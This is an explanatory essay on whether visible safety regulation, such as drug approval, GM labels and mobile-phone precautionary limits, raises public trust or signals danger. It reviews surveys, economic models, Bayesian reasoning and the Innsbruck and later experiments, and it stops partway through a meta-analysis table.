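# Does Visible Safety Regulation Raise Public Trust in a Technology or Signal Danger?

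## What is the dispute, and what would count as an answer?

People rarely notice most of the safety rules that protect them. Visible regulation is any safety rule or official act that ordinary people can notice, such as the official approval of a medicine, a compulsory label on food, a tighter limit on emissions from phone masts, or a halt to a vaccination programme. It may change both how safe a technology is and how safe people believe it to be. Policymakers, industry groups and researchers disagree about whether it makes people more confident or more afraid.

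The optimistic view has vocal defenders in the debate over artificial intelligence. In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argues that a lack of rules holds AI back. She writes that making AI safe before it can be sold is "a faster route to promote public confidence in adoption". Her colleague Nuala Polo gives the reason in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* (2025), saying that people who do not trust government policy to protect them "are less likely to adopt new technologies". The European Commission made the same argument before it proposed its AI Act. Its 2020 White Paper, examined in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), named lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and promised rules that would give citizens the confidence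 to use it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, takes the other side, arguing in *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use* (2018) that "the conventional wisdom about the connection between regulation and trust is wrong". It uses bicycle helmets as an example. If the standard already requires a helmet to survive a two-metre fall onto an anvil, raising the requirement to three metres will hardly make anyone trust cycling more, because the existing helmet protects against most common accidents. On this account, trust rises once, when basic protection arrives, and then stays flat. Stricter rules beyond that point may even reduce use of the technology, since they cost firms money and leave them less to spend on new services.

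The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. ITIF grants that a reasonable baseline of protection can raise trust, and Parker complains that Britain has yet to pass a general AI law. Both could be right if introducing a first rule reassures people but tightening an existing one does not. The answer for a given technology would then depend largely on whether it already has baseline protection.

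A third claim, more troubling for regulators, is that regulation can itself signal danger. ITIF suggests in passing that people may read strict privacy law as a government warning about the technology. The board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) was more definite in a 2012 statement on genetically modified (GM) food, which said that a compulsory label "can only serve to mislead and falsely alarm consumers". Yet the same statement cites the testing that each new GM crop must pass for regulatory approval as a reason for confidence, so the board evidently expected required testing to reassure people even though it thought a required label would alarm them.

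There are three possible answers. Trust may rise because people believe the rule makes the product safer or better tested. This is the reassurance effect. Perceived risk, meaning how dangerous people judge a product to be regardless of its measured danger, may rise because people infer that officials had a reason to act. This is the danger-signal effect. Or nothing may change on average, which could mean that nobody noticed the rule or that it reassured some people and alarmed about as many others.

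The answer may also depend on the form of the rule. The available evidence covers five:

- precautionary limits, which restrict exposure or use before anyone has established harm;
- labels and notices that the law obliges firms to show;
- pre-market approval, under which a firm may sell a product only after a regulator has reviewed tests of it;
- inspection and enforcement, from fines to the inspectors who live near each American nuclear plant and work only there;
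- suspensions, in which a regulator halts a product already in use.

### Trust in what?

Trust in a technology is the willingness to rely on it without being able to check its safety oneself. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, draw on sociology for a similar definition, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Someone who sees no possible harm in a product is therefore not trusting it. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score trusts the score only if she understands that it could be wrong and that a wrong score would harm her.

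The same paper treats trust as the belief that a particular "contract", meaning some expected behaviour, will hold. A patient might trust a diagnostic program to keep his records private but not to read his scan. A privacy law could then change the first belief without changing the second, and a survey that asked him only whether he trusts "AI" would not distinguish between them.

Studies of regulation often merge four outcomes that should be treated separately: trust in the technology, trust in the firm that sells it, trust in the regulator, and adoption. Trust in the regulator is the belief that it is competent, honest and on the public's side. Adoption is actual use or purchase, not a stated intention to use. If an agency fines a carmaker for hiding a brake fault, for example, the public may think better of the agency and worse of the carmaker, feel much the same about cars, and buy as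 many as before.

Trust and adoption can also diverge in practice. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (University of Melbourne, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of them used AI with some regularity, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Trust had fallen and adoption had grown since an earlier survey of 17 countries, which predated ChatGPT, so using adoption as a proxy for trust would have wrongly suggested that trust had risen.

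Adoption depends on more than trust, so evidence that rules speed up adoption does not necessarily show that they raise trust. ITIF attributes declining use to effects on costs and supply, which would occur even if consumers had never heard of the law. Parker's best examples are family doctors who see the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, police forces that hesitate to use newer biometric tools without a legal framework, and insurers that want to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. All of them are worried at least partly about legality and liability. A clear statute might well persuade them to buy the technology without making patients or passers-by trust it more.

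### Why regulated and unregulated technologies make a poor comparison

Comparing public trust in strictly and loosely regulated technologies would not by itself settle the dispute, because governments do not decide at random how strictly to regulate each one.

Legislators write more rules for reactors than for bookshelves because reactors are more dangerous. If people also fear reactors more, that is probably because of the danger rather than the rules.

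An accident can lead to both stricter regulation and greater public fear. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the roughly two million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation above the usual background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Public fear and distrust still grew, and the NRC broadened its rules and oversight. Because the accident caused both changes, an analyst who had only the figures for 1978 and 1982 might wrongly conclude that the stricter rules had frightened the public.

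Distrust also creates demand for rules. This is the problem of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues, compared up to 57 countries. It measured distrust by the share of people who said that one needs to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of legal steps needed to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation between countries. The link remained after adjustment for income, education and population, but it did not hold among poor countries alone.

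Aghion and colleagues explain the link between trust and regulation with a model in which voters choose whether to restrict who may go into business. Where people expect entrepreneurs to pollute or cheat, they vote for controls, even knowing that the officials who apply them take bribes. Regulation also discourages trust in the model, because families who expect a heavily regulated and corrupt society have less reason to bring up honest children. A country can settle into a stable state of either high trust and light rules or low trust and heavy rules. Aghion and colleagues concede that the two effects are hard to separate statistically, because outside factors that shift trust tend to shift regulation as well. They studied business licences and general trust, not product safety, so their figures are of little use for estimating the size of any effect of a safety rule. But the difficulty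 of telling whether distrust leads to regulation or regulation to distrust applies to safety rules too. In a late-2025 British poll that Parker reports, 89 per cent thought independent regulation of AI important, while 84 per cent worried that the government would put the technology sector ahead of the public when it regulated.

People who trust a technology's regulator tend to accept the technology, but this correlation could appear even if regulation had no effect on acceptance. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of British survey data about GM food to compare an account in which trust in regulation causes acceptance with one in which trust follows from acceptance. The data favoured the second. A general feeling for or against GM food explained much of the overlap between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust in regulation and acceptance, and people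 who disliked the food also rated its regulators lower. GM food may be an unusually emotive case, and *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a review of the field, concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people asked.

### What each kind of study can establish

Let Yᵢ(1) be person *i*'s trust in a technology if the rule exists, and Yᵢ(0) the same person's trust if it does not. The effect of the rule on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both values, because the rule either exists or does not, so every method has to estimate the missing one.

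In a survey experiment, researchers tell a randomly chosen half of their participants that a regulator has approved a product, tell the other half nothing about approval, and compare average trust. The second group stands in for how the first would have responded without the message. Because assignment is random, the groups do not differ systematically in temperament, past experience or prior distrust. This method isolates cause better than any other available for this question, but it measures only the effect of reading a sentence in a questionnaire, usually on attitudes stated minutes later. People hear about a real rule amid headlines and political opposition, and they have months to forget it. Some participants may already know about a well-publicised rule, in which case telling them about it would change little.

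Difference-in-differences studies examine real rules by comparing the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose that 50 per cent of people in one country trust a product before a new labelling law and 56 per cent after it, while trust in a neighbouring country without the law rises from 48 to 52 per cent. The estimated effect is (56 − 50) − (52 − 48), or 2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that trust would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the law. ITIF's comparison of internet use in Europe and the United States around a European privacy law takes this approach, but the two markets may have been growing at different rates for other reasons. When the outcome is sales or use, the method measures actual behaviour but cannot by itself distinguish a loss of trust from a rise in price.

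Opinion polls show how many people hold a view and, if repeated, whether that number is changing, but they do not show why. Pollsters often try to find out by asking people to report or predict their own reactions. For instance, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

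*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives good reason to distrust such answers. One of its examples is a 2017 Alabama poll that asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Twenty-nine per cent said "more likely". Few of them can have warmed to Moore because of the allegations; they were saying that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, in which people who are asked how their opinion changed instead report their current opinion. When the researchers let some participants state their level of support first, the exaggerated changes shrank substantially. They recommend asking people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. This method produces results closer to experimental benchmarks,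 although it still measures only what people believe about their own reactions. By the same logic, some of the 72 per cent were probably expressing approval of regulation, or unease about AI. Their answer is solid evidence that people want laws, but it is a weak guide to how laws would affect their comfort.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour because people give up nothing by saying no on a questionnaire. The review *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (2015) describes an experiment at roadside stalls in five European countries, where shops sell almost no GM food. Researchers offered identical fruit labelled "organic", "conventional" or "spray-free GM". At equal prices, the fruit labelled GM took around a fifth of sales. With a 15 per cent discount on it and a 15 per cent premium on the organic fruit, its share reached 43 per cent in Sweden, 36 in Germany,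 33 in France and 30 in Britain. The GM label also advertised that the fruit was spray-free, so the figures do not measure tolerance for GM alone. The laboratory study *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* (2021) points the same way. Labels marking the presence or absence of GM ingredients did not affect students' choices, whatever they thought of the danger.

Experiments with real purchases are scarce, however. Siegrist notes that most research on trust and risk relies on surveys that reveal little about causes.

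### When more trust is worse

Higher trust is good only if the product deserves it, though both sides of the policy argument tend to treat it as the goal. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues distinguish warranted trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is, from unwarranted trust, which does not. An approval stamp that raised confidence in a faulty device without improving the device would do harm, and the more it reassured people, the more harm it would do. More trust would not obviously help the employees in the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent of whom said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent of whom said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

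Distrust can also be warranted. A suspension that scares people away from a contaminated drug has worked as intended. The AAAS board objected that GM labels would "falsely" alarm consumers because it held that eating GM food is no riskier than eating conventional food. If the food were dangerous, causing that alarm would be the purpose of the label.

Official language can obscure the difference between being trusted and deserving trust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* mainly criticizes the Act for conflating trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. A system may pass an assessment because its risks are considered acceptable, and citizens may or may not trust it afterwards, but neither fact settles whether they should. A study that finds a rule raised or lowered trust therefore answers only half of the question. The other half is whether that trust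 was warranted, which requires a measure of how safe the product was that no attitude survey can supply.

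## How can a safety rule reassure people or alarm them?

The fullest account of the reassurance effect concerns pre-market approval. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, argue that an approval requirement can make people more willing to use a product even if it barely improves the product's safety, because it forces firms to produce evidence they would not otherwise have gathered. The paper was a response to proposals, made around the 2008 financial crisis, to review mortgages and credit cards for safety before banks could sell them. Its main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone may market it.

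### How a veto makes firms test more

The model has a firm, a regulator and a product of quality *x*, a number between 0 and 1. For a medicine, *x* could be the share of patients it helps. Nobody knows *x* exactly, so the model describes beliefs about it with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. In the notation of the 2009 working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Beta(θ, *n*) represents the belief of someone who has seen θ successes in *n* trials. The best estimate of quality is θ/*n*. The variance, which measures how far the true quality may lie from that estimate, is θ(*n* − θ)/(*n*²(*n* + 1)).

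Suppose a medicine has helped 4 patients out of 10, giving an estimate of 0.40 and a variance of 0.0218. The firm tries it on one more patient, who recovers. The belief becomes Beta(5, 11), with an estimate of 0.45 and a variance of 0.0207. If a twelfth patient does not recover, the belief becomes Beta(5, 12), with an estimate of 0.42 and a variance of 0.0187. After these two trials, the estimate is close to its starting value, but the variance is about 14 per cent lower. A surprising result can temporarily increase the variance, but on average each trial reduces it.

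The firm knows slightly more than the regulator. In this illustration, its product is either a stronger type (4 successes in 10) or a weaker type (3 in 10), and the regulator can only guess at the odds. The firm may pay for up to two experiments, whose results are public, and then submit the product or withdraw it. Approval is worth *x* to the firm and *x* − *k* to the regulator, where *k* is the regulator's standard, set here at 0.41. The firm therefore gains from selling anything that works at all, while the regulator wants only products whose expected quality exceeds *k*.

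Without a regulator, the firm sells immediately, because an experiment costs money and doesn't improve the product. With the veto, the firm has to run an experiment or give up, because 0.40 and 0.30 are both below 0.41 and so neither type can win approval untested.

After one success, the stronger product has an estimate of 0.45 and deserves approval, while the weaker one has 0.36 and does not. But the regulator sees the same single success in both cases. If it thinks most applicants are strong, it approves them all. If it thinks weak ones are common, it can randomly refuse just enough early applications that a weak firm gains nothing by applying early, or it can require every firm to run a second experiment before approval. Either policy leads to more testing. After two experiments, the stronger product passes even if one failed, with an estimate of 5/12 (0.42), while the weaker one needs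 two successes to reach the same estimate.

The regulator still makes mistakes, approving some weak products and refusing some strong ones. The average quality of what firms submit is often exactly *k*, the least the regulator will accept. But the veto reliably makes quality more certain. Carpenter and colleagues prove that it narrows the range of quality consumers face, although neither the firm nor the regulator values certainty for its own sake.

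### Why better evidence leads to more use

Cautious people have an obvious reason to prefer a well-tested product. The more surprising result concerns risk-neutral consumers, who care only about average quality. In the model, each consumer uses one product at a time and learns how good it is from experience. That experience is noisy, so a bad week may be due to the product or to chance. The consumer abandons the product when her running estimate of its quality falls below a threshold, which depends on how attractive the next-best product looks.

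The result depends on switching being costly. Consider a patient whose blood-pressure drug works poorly. If she knows little about the alternative, she stays with the poor drug longer because she might switch and regret it. She switches sooner if trials have already narrowed the uncertainty. Carpenter's slides, *Approval Regulation*, state that the risk-neutral result holds "given strictly positive cost of product switching". Where switching costs nothing, uncertainty can even attract a risk-neutral user, who can try the unknown product and keep it only if it turns out well. The model therefore fits medicines and mortgages better than phone apps that people can easily delete.

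Two further predictions follow. Consumers may adopt a regulated product faster than an unregulated one that looks slightly better at first. They should also respond more to price, because doubts about quality no longer keep them from choosing a cheaper alternative. Economists who oppose entry rules usually expect them to restrict supply, raise prices and reduce use. Carpenter accepts that prices may rise but expects demand to grow. He proposes checking whether consumption rises or falls once the rule takes effect, a test discussed later with the evidence on approved products.

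### What the regulator must be able to do

Carpenter and colleagues attribute the whole effect to two powers. The regulator must be able to make firms run experiments before selling a product, and it must be able to refuse the product or withdraw it later. The power to remove products quickly can replace the power to keep them off the market in the first place. By this standard, an agency that only publishes advice would not produce the effect, and neither would one that bans products without requiring tests.

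Rasmusen (2015) argues in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that drug law would still be largely effective even if the FDA allowed every drug onto the market and put a seal on those proved safe and effective, because doctors and patients would look for the seal. His argument depends on buyers shunning unsealed drugs, which would lead firms to run trials to earn the seal. If many people bought unsealed drugs anyway, firms could skip the trials, and there would be less evidence to support confidence.

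A ban can also reassure people about whatever remains on sale. Wickelgren (2023), in *The effect of consumer inferences on privacy regulation when information is costly*, models services that may intrude on users' privacy, where users can learn how much only through research. If the government prohibits the worst services, people can infer that anything still available falls below the prohibited level of risk. A tax on risky services gives them little basis for that inference. The ban also changes how much research people do for themselves, so it doesn't simply add to what they already knew.

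The approval model leaves out much that matters in practice. It covers a single firm facing the regulator once, and it omits fraud, sudden accidents, the biases that lead people to misread evidence, and most of the costs of running an approval system. It also assumes that consumers see the test results, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even published trials often don't reach the people choosing between products. Above all, the confidence effect disappears if people think the regulator is negligent, duped or colluding with the firm. A distrusted regulator can still keep bad products off the market, but its decisions don't make consumers any more certain.

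An official approval can deserve less trust when the potential profit is very large, even if the test behind it is honest. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) considers a company that submits a placebo under a rule requiring two successful trials. The placebo would be approved about once in 1,600 attempts. On average, the company loses $49 million if approval would bring a profit of $1 billion and $44 million if it would bring $10 billion, but gains $13 million if it would bring $100 billion. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses a simplified model in which a company can profit even from an ineffective drug. Under the same rule, it puts the share of false approvals at 1.25 per cent for a $1 billion drug and 12.5 per cent for a $10 billion one.

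A regulator also needs an incentive to enforce the rules. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model a game between users, AI developers and regulators, in which members of each group copy strategies that work well for others in their group. Enforcement costs the regulator money, but its funding depends only on people adopting the technology. The regulator therefore always earns more by cutting corners, and no punishment for unsafe developers, however severe, changes this, because the regulator does not impose it. The outcome improves if governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, as long as the technology is not too risky for users. It also improves if users can see each regulator's record and refuse to adopt when the record is bad, as long as enforcement is not too expensive. In the second case, regulators do their job because the public is ready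 to withhold trust. *Trust or Check?* (2026) objects that earlier models of this type equate trust with adoption. It is therefore safest to read these results as being about use.

### What people infer from the existence of a rule

Consumers in the approval model never ask why officials made a rule in the first place. The danger-signal effect depends on their asking.

Dharmapala and McAdams (2003), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, explain how people could learn facts from a law. According to the theorem, if the members of a group want the same thing, judge independently, vote honestly and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right more often than any one member. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three voters is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the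 time. So if a legislature bans smoking in public places, a citizen has reason to think smoke is more harmful than she had supposed, even if no legislator knows more about it than she does.

In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams adds that the same ban might reveal growing disapproval of smoking as well as a new belief among lawmakers that smoking is harmful. In his later work, as Rasmusen summarises it, a heavier penalty also suggests that many people have been getting away with the offence. A new fine for concealing safety faults might therefore lead the public to suspect that firms often conceal them. McAdams's example is Israeli day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents may have learned that lateness was common, but they may also have begun to treat the fine as a price worth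 paying.

People learn none of this from a law if they think it reflects only lobbying. Rasmusen imagines the chicken industry pressing the government to call cholesterol unhealthy while the beef industry presses for the opposite. Someone who believes the better lobbyists won learns nothing about cholesterol from the outcome.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how inference and protection combine. People initially put the chance that a product is dangerous at 0.2. They believe that officials would issue a safety rule with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.3 if it were safe, perhaps because officials sometimes act from excessive caution. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of danger once people have seen the rule:

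(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The rule has raised the suspected chance of danger from 0.2 to 0.43, but people may also expect it to prevent some of the harm. Perceived risk can be treated as the chance of danger multiplied by the harm a dangerous product would do. If people think the rule removes a share *r* of that harm, perceived risk goes from 0.2 times the harm to 0.43 × (1 − *r*) times the harm. It falls only if *r* exceeds 1 − 0.2/0.43, or about 53 per cent. A rule that people expect to prevent half the harm would still leave them more worried than before.

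In general, perceived risk falls only if

*r* > 1 − (prior chance of danger / posterior chance of danger),

where "prior" means before seeing the rule and "posterior" means after. Substituting Bayes' rule turns the threshold into (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*/*a*), where *p* is the prior chance of danger, *a* is the probability of the rule if the product is dangerous and *b* is its probability if the product is safe.

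A routine rule is one that officials would issue whether or not there was a danger, so *a* equals *b* and the threshold is zero. Such a rule gives people no evidence of danger, and any protection they think it provides lowers the risk they perceive. That may be why a fire extinguisher in an office corridor doesn't alarm people. The formula implies that a rule most damages confidence in products people had thought safe. If *a* and *b* stay as they were in the example that gave a threshold of 53 per cent, but the prior is 0.8, the threshold falls to 13 per cent, because people who already expected danger learn little from the rule and have more to gain from protection.

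Approval reassures people by the same arithmetic. Officials are more likely to approve a safe product than a dangerous one, so *b* is larger than *a*. If they would approve 80 per cent of safe products and 10 per cent of dangerous ones, approval lowers the chance of danger from 0.2 to 0.03, not counting any further protection. However, announcing that a technology will now need approval could alarm people, even though each later approval could reassure them.

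### A test of the inference theory

Tena-Sánchez and León (2018), in *Is there an “informative” function of law?*, looked for this kind of inference in an online experiment with 505 people. All of them read that three studies had linked prolonged, close exposure to LED lights with eye damage and that a fourth had found no real evidence of it. Four of the five groups also learned that a "legislative body" of randomly chosen participants had voted on a ban. These four groups differed in whether the ban passed and whether the voters had seen an expert report. Payments gave the voters a reason to vote in line with the report or, if they had not seen it, with what they expected it to say. Everyone then rated how much regular exposure raised a person's chance of cataracts, on a five-point scale from no increase to certainty.

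None of the four groups differed significantly from the group that heard of no vote. When the researchers pooled the two groups told of a ban, the average rating was 1.98, against 1.73 in the comparison group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. This is weak support, since the difference was significant only after pooling. The average was almost the same whether the voters had seen the expert report (1.98) or not (1.97), although a ban by informed voters should be stronger evidence of danger.

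If people infer danger from a rule, they should also infer safety from a decision against one, but this second prediction failed. In the illustration above, people who learned that officials had considered the product and issued no rule should cut the chance of danger from 0.2 to about 0.03. Yet participants who heard that the ban had failed gave an average rating of 1.74, almost the same as the comparison group. This may be partly because ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. But the pattern also suggests that people do not treat laws as a careful statistician would. *Rationality, frames, and social influence* (Leon-Medina, Noguera and Tena-Sánchez, 2012), from the same research group, proposes that a ban instead puts people in a conformist frame of mind, in which they adopt the belief they think most of their peers hold. A rule could then raise perceived risk without anyone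 reasoning about why officials made it.

### Attention and control

A rule can also alarm people by drawing their attention to a danger. Many people have never considered whether a kitchen appliance gives off radiation, so they perceive almost no risk from it until they see a notice about radiation. They don't have to infer anything about officials' motives to be alarmed this way, so even a routine rule can have this effect.

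Suppose that half the population has never thought about a hazard and the other half puts the chance of danger at 0.2. Average perceived risk is then 0.1 times the possible harm. A routine rule brings the hazard to everyone's notice, and everyone expects it to remove 30 per cent of the harm. Everyone's perceived risk is now 0.14 times the original harm. The people who were already worried feel safer, but the average has risen by 40 per cent. In a survey that reported only the average, the rule would appear to have signalled danger, even though nobody had inferred anything from the officials' decision.

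Attention might also explain why news of the failed LED ban did not reassure anyone. Hearing that a ban had been considered could have cancelled the reassurance of its rejection. But the experiment gives this explanation little support, because the comparison group had also just read about eye damage.

A safety rule can reassure people by giving them some control over a risk. A label lets a shopper avoid an ingredient, a consent rule lets a patient refuse a procedure, and a public hearing gives residents some influence over where a company builds a mast. If people tolerate risks they have chosen more readily than risks others impose on them, such rules could increase acceptance without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. They could also ease the fear of being deceived, for example by requiring a firm to disclose an ingredient. These benefits depend on people having a real choice. A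 consent form warns patients about a risk but gives them no control over it if they have no usable alternative to signing.

The same safety rule often draws people's attention to a hazard and gives them control over it. A food label reminds shoppers of a possible hazard and lets them avoid it, so it could reassure or alarm them overall. The effect could depend on whether they have other products to choose from.

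### When should each effect win?

A safety rule will probably reassure people when they think it removes much of the harm, it looks routine, they were already worried, and it gives them a real choice. It will probably alarm them when it seems to respond to a new discovery, concerns something they thought was safe or had never considered, and offers little visible protection.

These conditions may explain why a first rule might reassure people when a stricter one does not. People who know a technology has no safety rules may already be uneasy about it and may expect a first rule to prevent a good deal of harm. Tightening an existing rule usually adds less protection, and people may wonder what prompted the change. A first rule could still alarm people who had assumed basic rules already existed, because they would learn from it that they had been unprotected.

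People who think a regulator is competent and honest should take both its approvals and its warnings more seriously, so trust does not always make a rule more reassuring. The effect of distrust depends on the fault people see in the regulator. In the earlier illustration, suppose people think it acts on almost any pretext, issuing a rule with probability 0.95 if a product is dangerous and 0.8 if it is safe. The rule then needs to remove only about 13 per cent of the harm to lower perceived risk. If they think it is lax and acts only when it has to, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the rule must remove about 77 per cent. People who consider a regulator too close to industry could therefore find its rules the most alarming. They may also doubt that it will enforce them, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

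*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research showing that people who trust scientists and regulators accept GM food more readily, while people who distrust the food industry oppose it more. But Poortinga and Pidgeon's findings leave it unclear whether trust shapes these attitudes or the attitudes shape trust.

Applied to the five forms of visible regulation, these conditions give the following predictions.

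| Form of rule | What people may infer | Harm it seems to remove | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary limit | Officials suspect a danger | Often little, since nobody has established the harm | Alarm, especially about products people thought safe |
| Compulsory label or notice | Something is wrong, if only some products carry it | None directly, but buyers can avoid the product | Alarm if selective; little change if every product has one; a real choice may offset the alarm |
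| Pre-market approval | The product passed tests | The worst products stay off the market | Reassurance, if people trust the regulator |
| Inspection and enforcement | Firms break rules, and someone catches them | As much as officials visibly put right | More trust in the regulator, less in the firms it punishes |
| Suspension | Officials have found something serious | All of it during the halt, little once use resumes | Alarm that outlasts the halt, unless a review clears the product |

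Researchers can separate these routes by changing one feature of a rule at a time. If people are alarmed because they infer danger from the rule, they should calm down on learning that officials apply it to every product of its kind. If they are alarmed because the rule draws their attention to a hazard, that explanation should calm them much less, and people who already knew of the hazard should hardly react. If the rule affects people by giving them control, that effect should disappear when they lose the choice, even if the rule stays in place. The mobile phone experiments test alarm most directly because they concern precautionary limits.

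## Do precautionary limits make people more afraid?

Mobile phones are the main test case for precautionary measures because governments acted before anyone had established harm, and no accident had both frightened the public and led to tighter rules, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports that in 2000 Britain's Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones found that the balance of evidence showed no harm to health from phone radiation, but still recommended a precautionary approach until better evidence arrived. The paper also reports that Switzerland cut its exposure limits to a tenth in places where people spend long periods.

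*The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) notes that some authorities hoped to reduce public concern as well as protect health. By 2017, health authorities in 20 of 35 countries surveyed were advising people to reduce their exposure to mobile phone radiation, for example by using a headset or keeping calls short. Stricter legal limits are rarer, and they apply to phone masts rather than phones. People tend to worry more about masts, although many of them get more of their exposure from their phones. Phones also transmit more strongly when the nearest mast is far away, so removing a mast can increase the exposure of people living nearby. Stricter limits on masts may therefore respond to public concern but do little to reduce exposure.

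### The Innsbruck experiments

In October 2003, Wiedemann and Schütz gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, in Austria, a short text about "electrosmog", a popular term for the electromagnetic fields that phones and masts emit. Everyone read that there was a widespread debate about the risks and that the international commission that recommends exposure limits considered the current ones adequate. One set of participants read nothing about precautions. The others read one of three additions:

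- the commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible;
- many local communities wanted masts kept away from schools, day-care centres and hospitals;
- Switzerland had tightened its limits tenfold.

Each of the four precaution conditions had two versions, one with and one without a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient (a 4 × 2 design).

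Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. The average rating was higher in all three groups that read about precautions than in the group that did not. If the texts had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about 9 times in 1,000 (p = 0.009). Ratings were significantly higher in the groups that read about sensitive sites and Swiss limits, but the increase in the group that read about minimising exposure was not quite significant (p = 0.074). Before reading anything, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, so the precaution groups were probably not more fearful to begin with.

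The sentence about scientific uncertainty had no detectable effect. Wiedemann and Schütz found this surprising, since uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions, and they suggest that the sentence may have been too weak. Alternatively, people may pay more attention to what others do about a risk than to what scientists say about it, which would fit the danger-signal effect.

The second experiment, in March 2004, tested a precaution that might reassure people by giving them some control. Half of the 84 participants, again from the university, read that many local authorities wanted to involve residents in choosing mast sites. These participants had less trust that public health was protected (p = 0.021). They also felt slightly more threatened, but chance could easily explain that difference.

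These results are weaker evidence about regulation than they appear, because only one of the four precautionary texts described a rule in force. That rule protected people in Switzerland, and the readers were Austrian. The other texts reported a recommendation or a demand. Evidence of danger raises perceived risk if the reader gets no protection, by the reasoning in the previous section. The participation text likewise gave its readers no say over any mast.

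Böhmert describes a later experiment by the same two researchers in which people judged actual procedures for choosing a site. Participants rated a consensus-seeking round table highest for openness and for attention to residents' concerns. A binding vote by residents of the building that would carry the antenna scored no better than coordination with local officials. The researchers also measured trust in health protection, but Böhmert reports no matching gain there.

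### Did the result hold up?

The first replication supported the finding about fear but not the one about trust. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, studied 639 people at two Swiss universities. Information about precautions again raised concern. It did not raise trust in health protection, but according to Böhmert's review, it did not lower trust either. The researchers warned that risk managers who adopt precautions only to reassure the public "will probably fail".

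In a larger study, *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran the same experiment in nine countries, varying the precaution described, the framing of the message and whether people rated phones or masts first. The results only partly supported the prediction that information about precautions would raise perceived risk. The effects were weaker than those found earlier and differed between countries.

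Precautions included in a full booklet did not measurably add to readers' concern. Cousin and Siegrist (2011), in *Cell Phones and Health Concerns*, gave 408 Swiss citizens booklets about mobile communication and questioned them before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Concern about phones rose and stayed higher, while views of masts tended to become less negative. Leaving out the precautionary recommendations made no significant difference to either. They conclude that the information itself had raised concern, perhaps because the booklets corrected common misconceptions about where exposure comes from. The recommendations did affect behaviour. According to Böhmert, 54 per cent of those who received them changed how they used their phones within two weeks, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

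Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2020), in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, pooled the experiments' results statistically in a meta-analysis. (Boehmert and Böhmert are the same person.) They measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Perceived risk of | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
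|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Phone masts | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Electromagnetic fields in general | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.34 |

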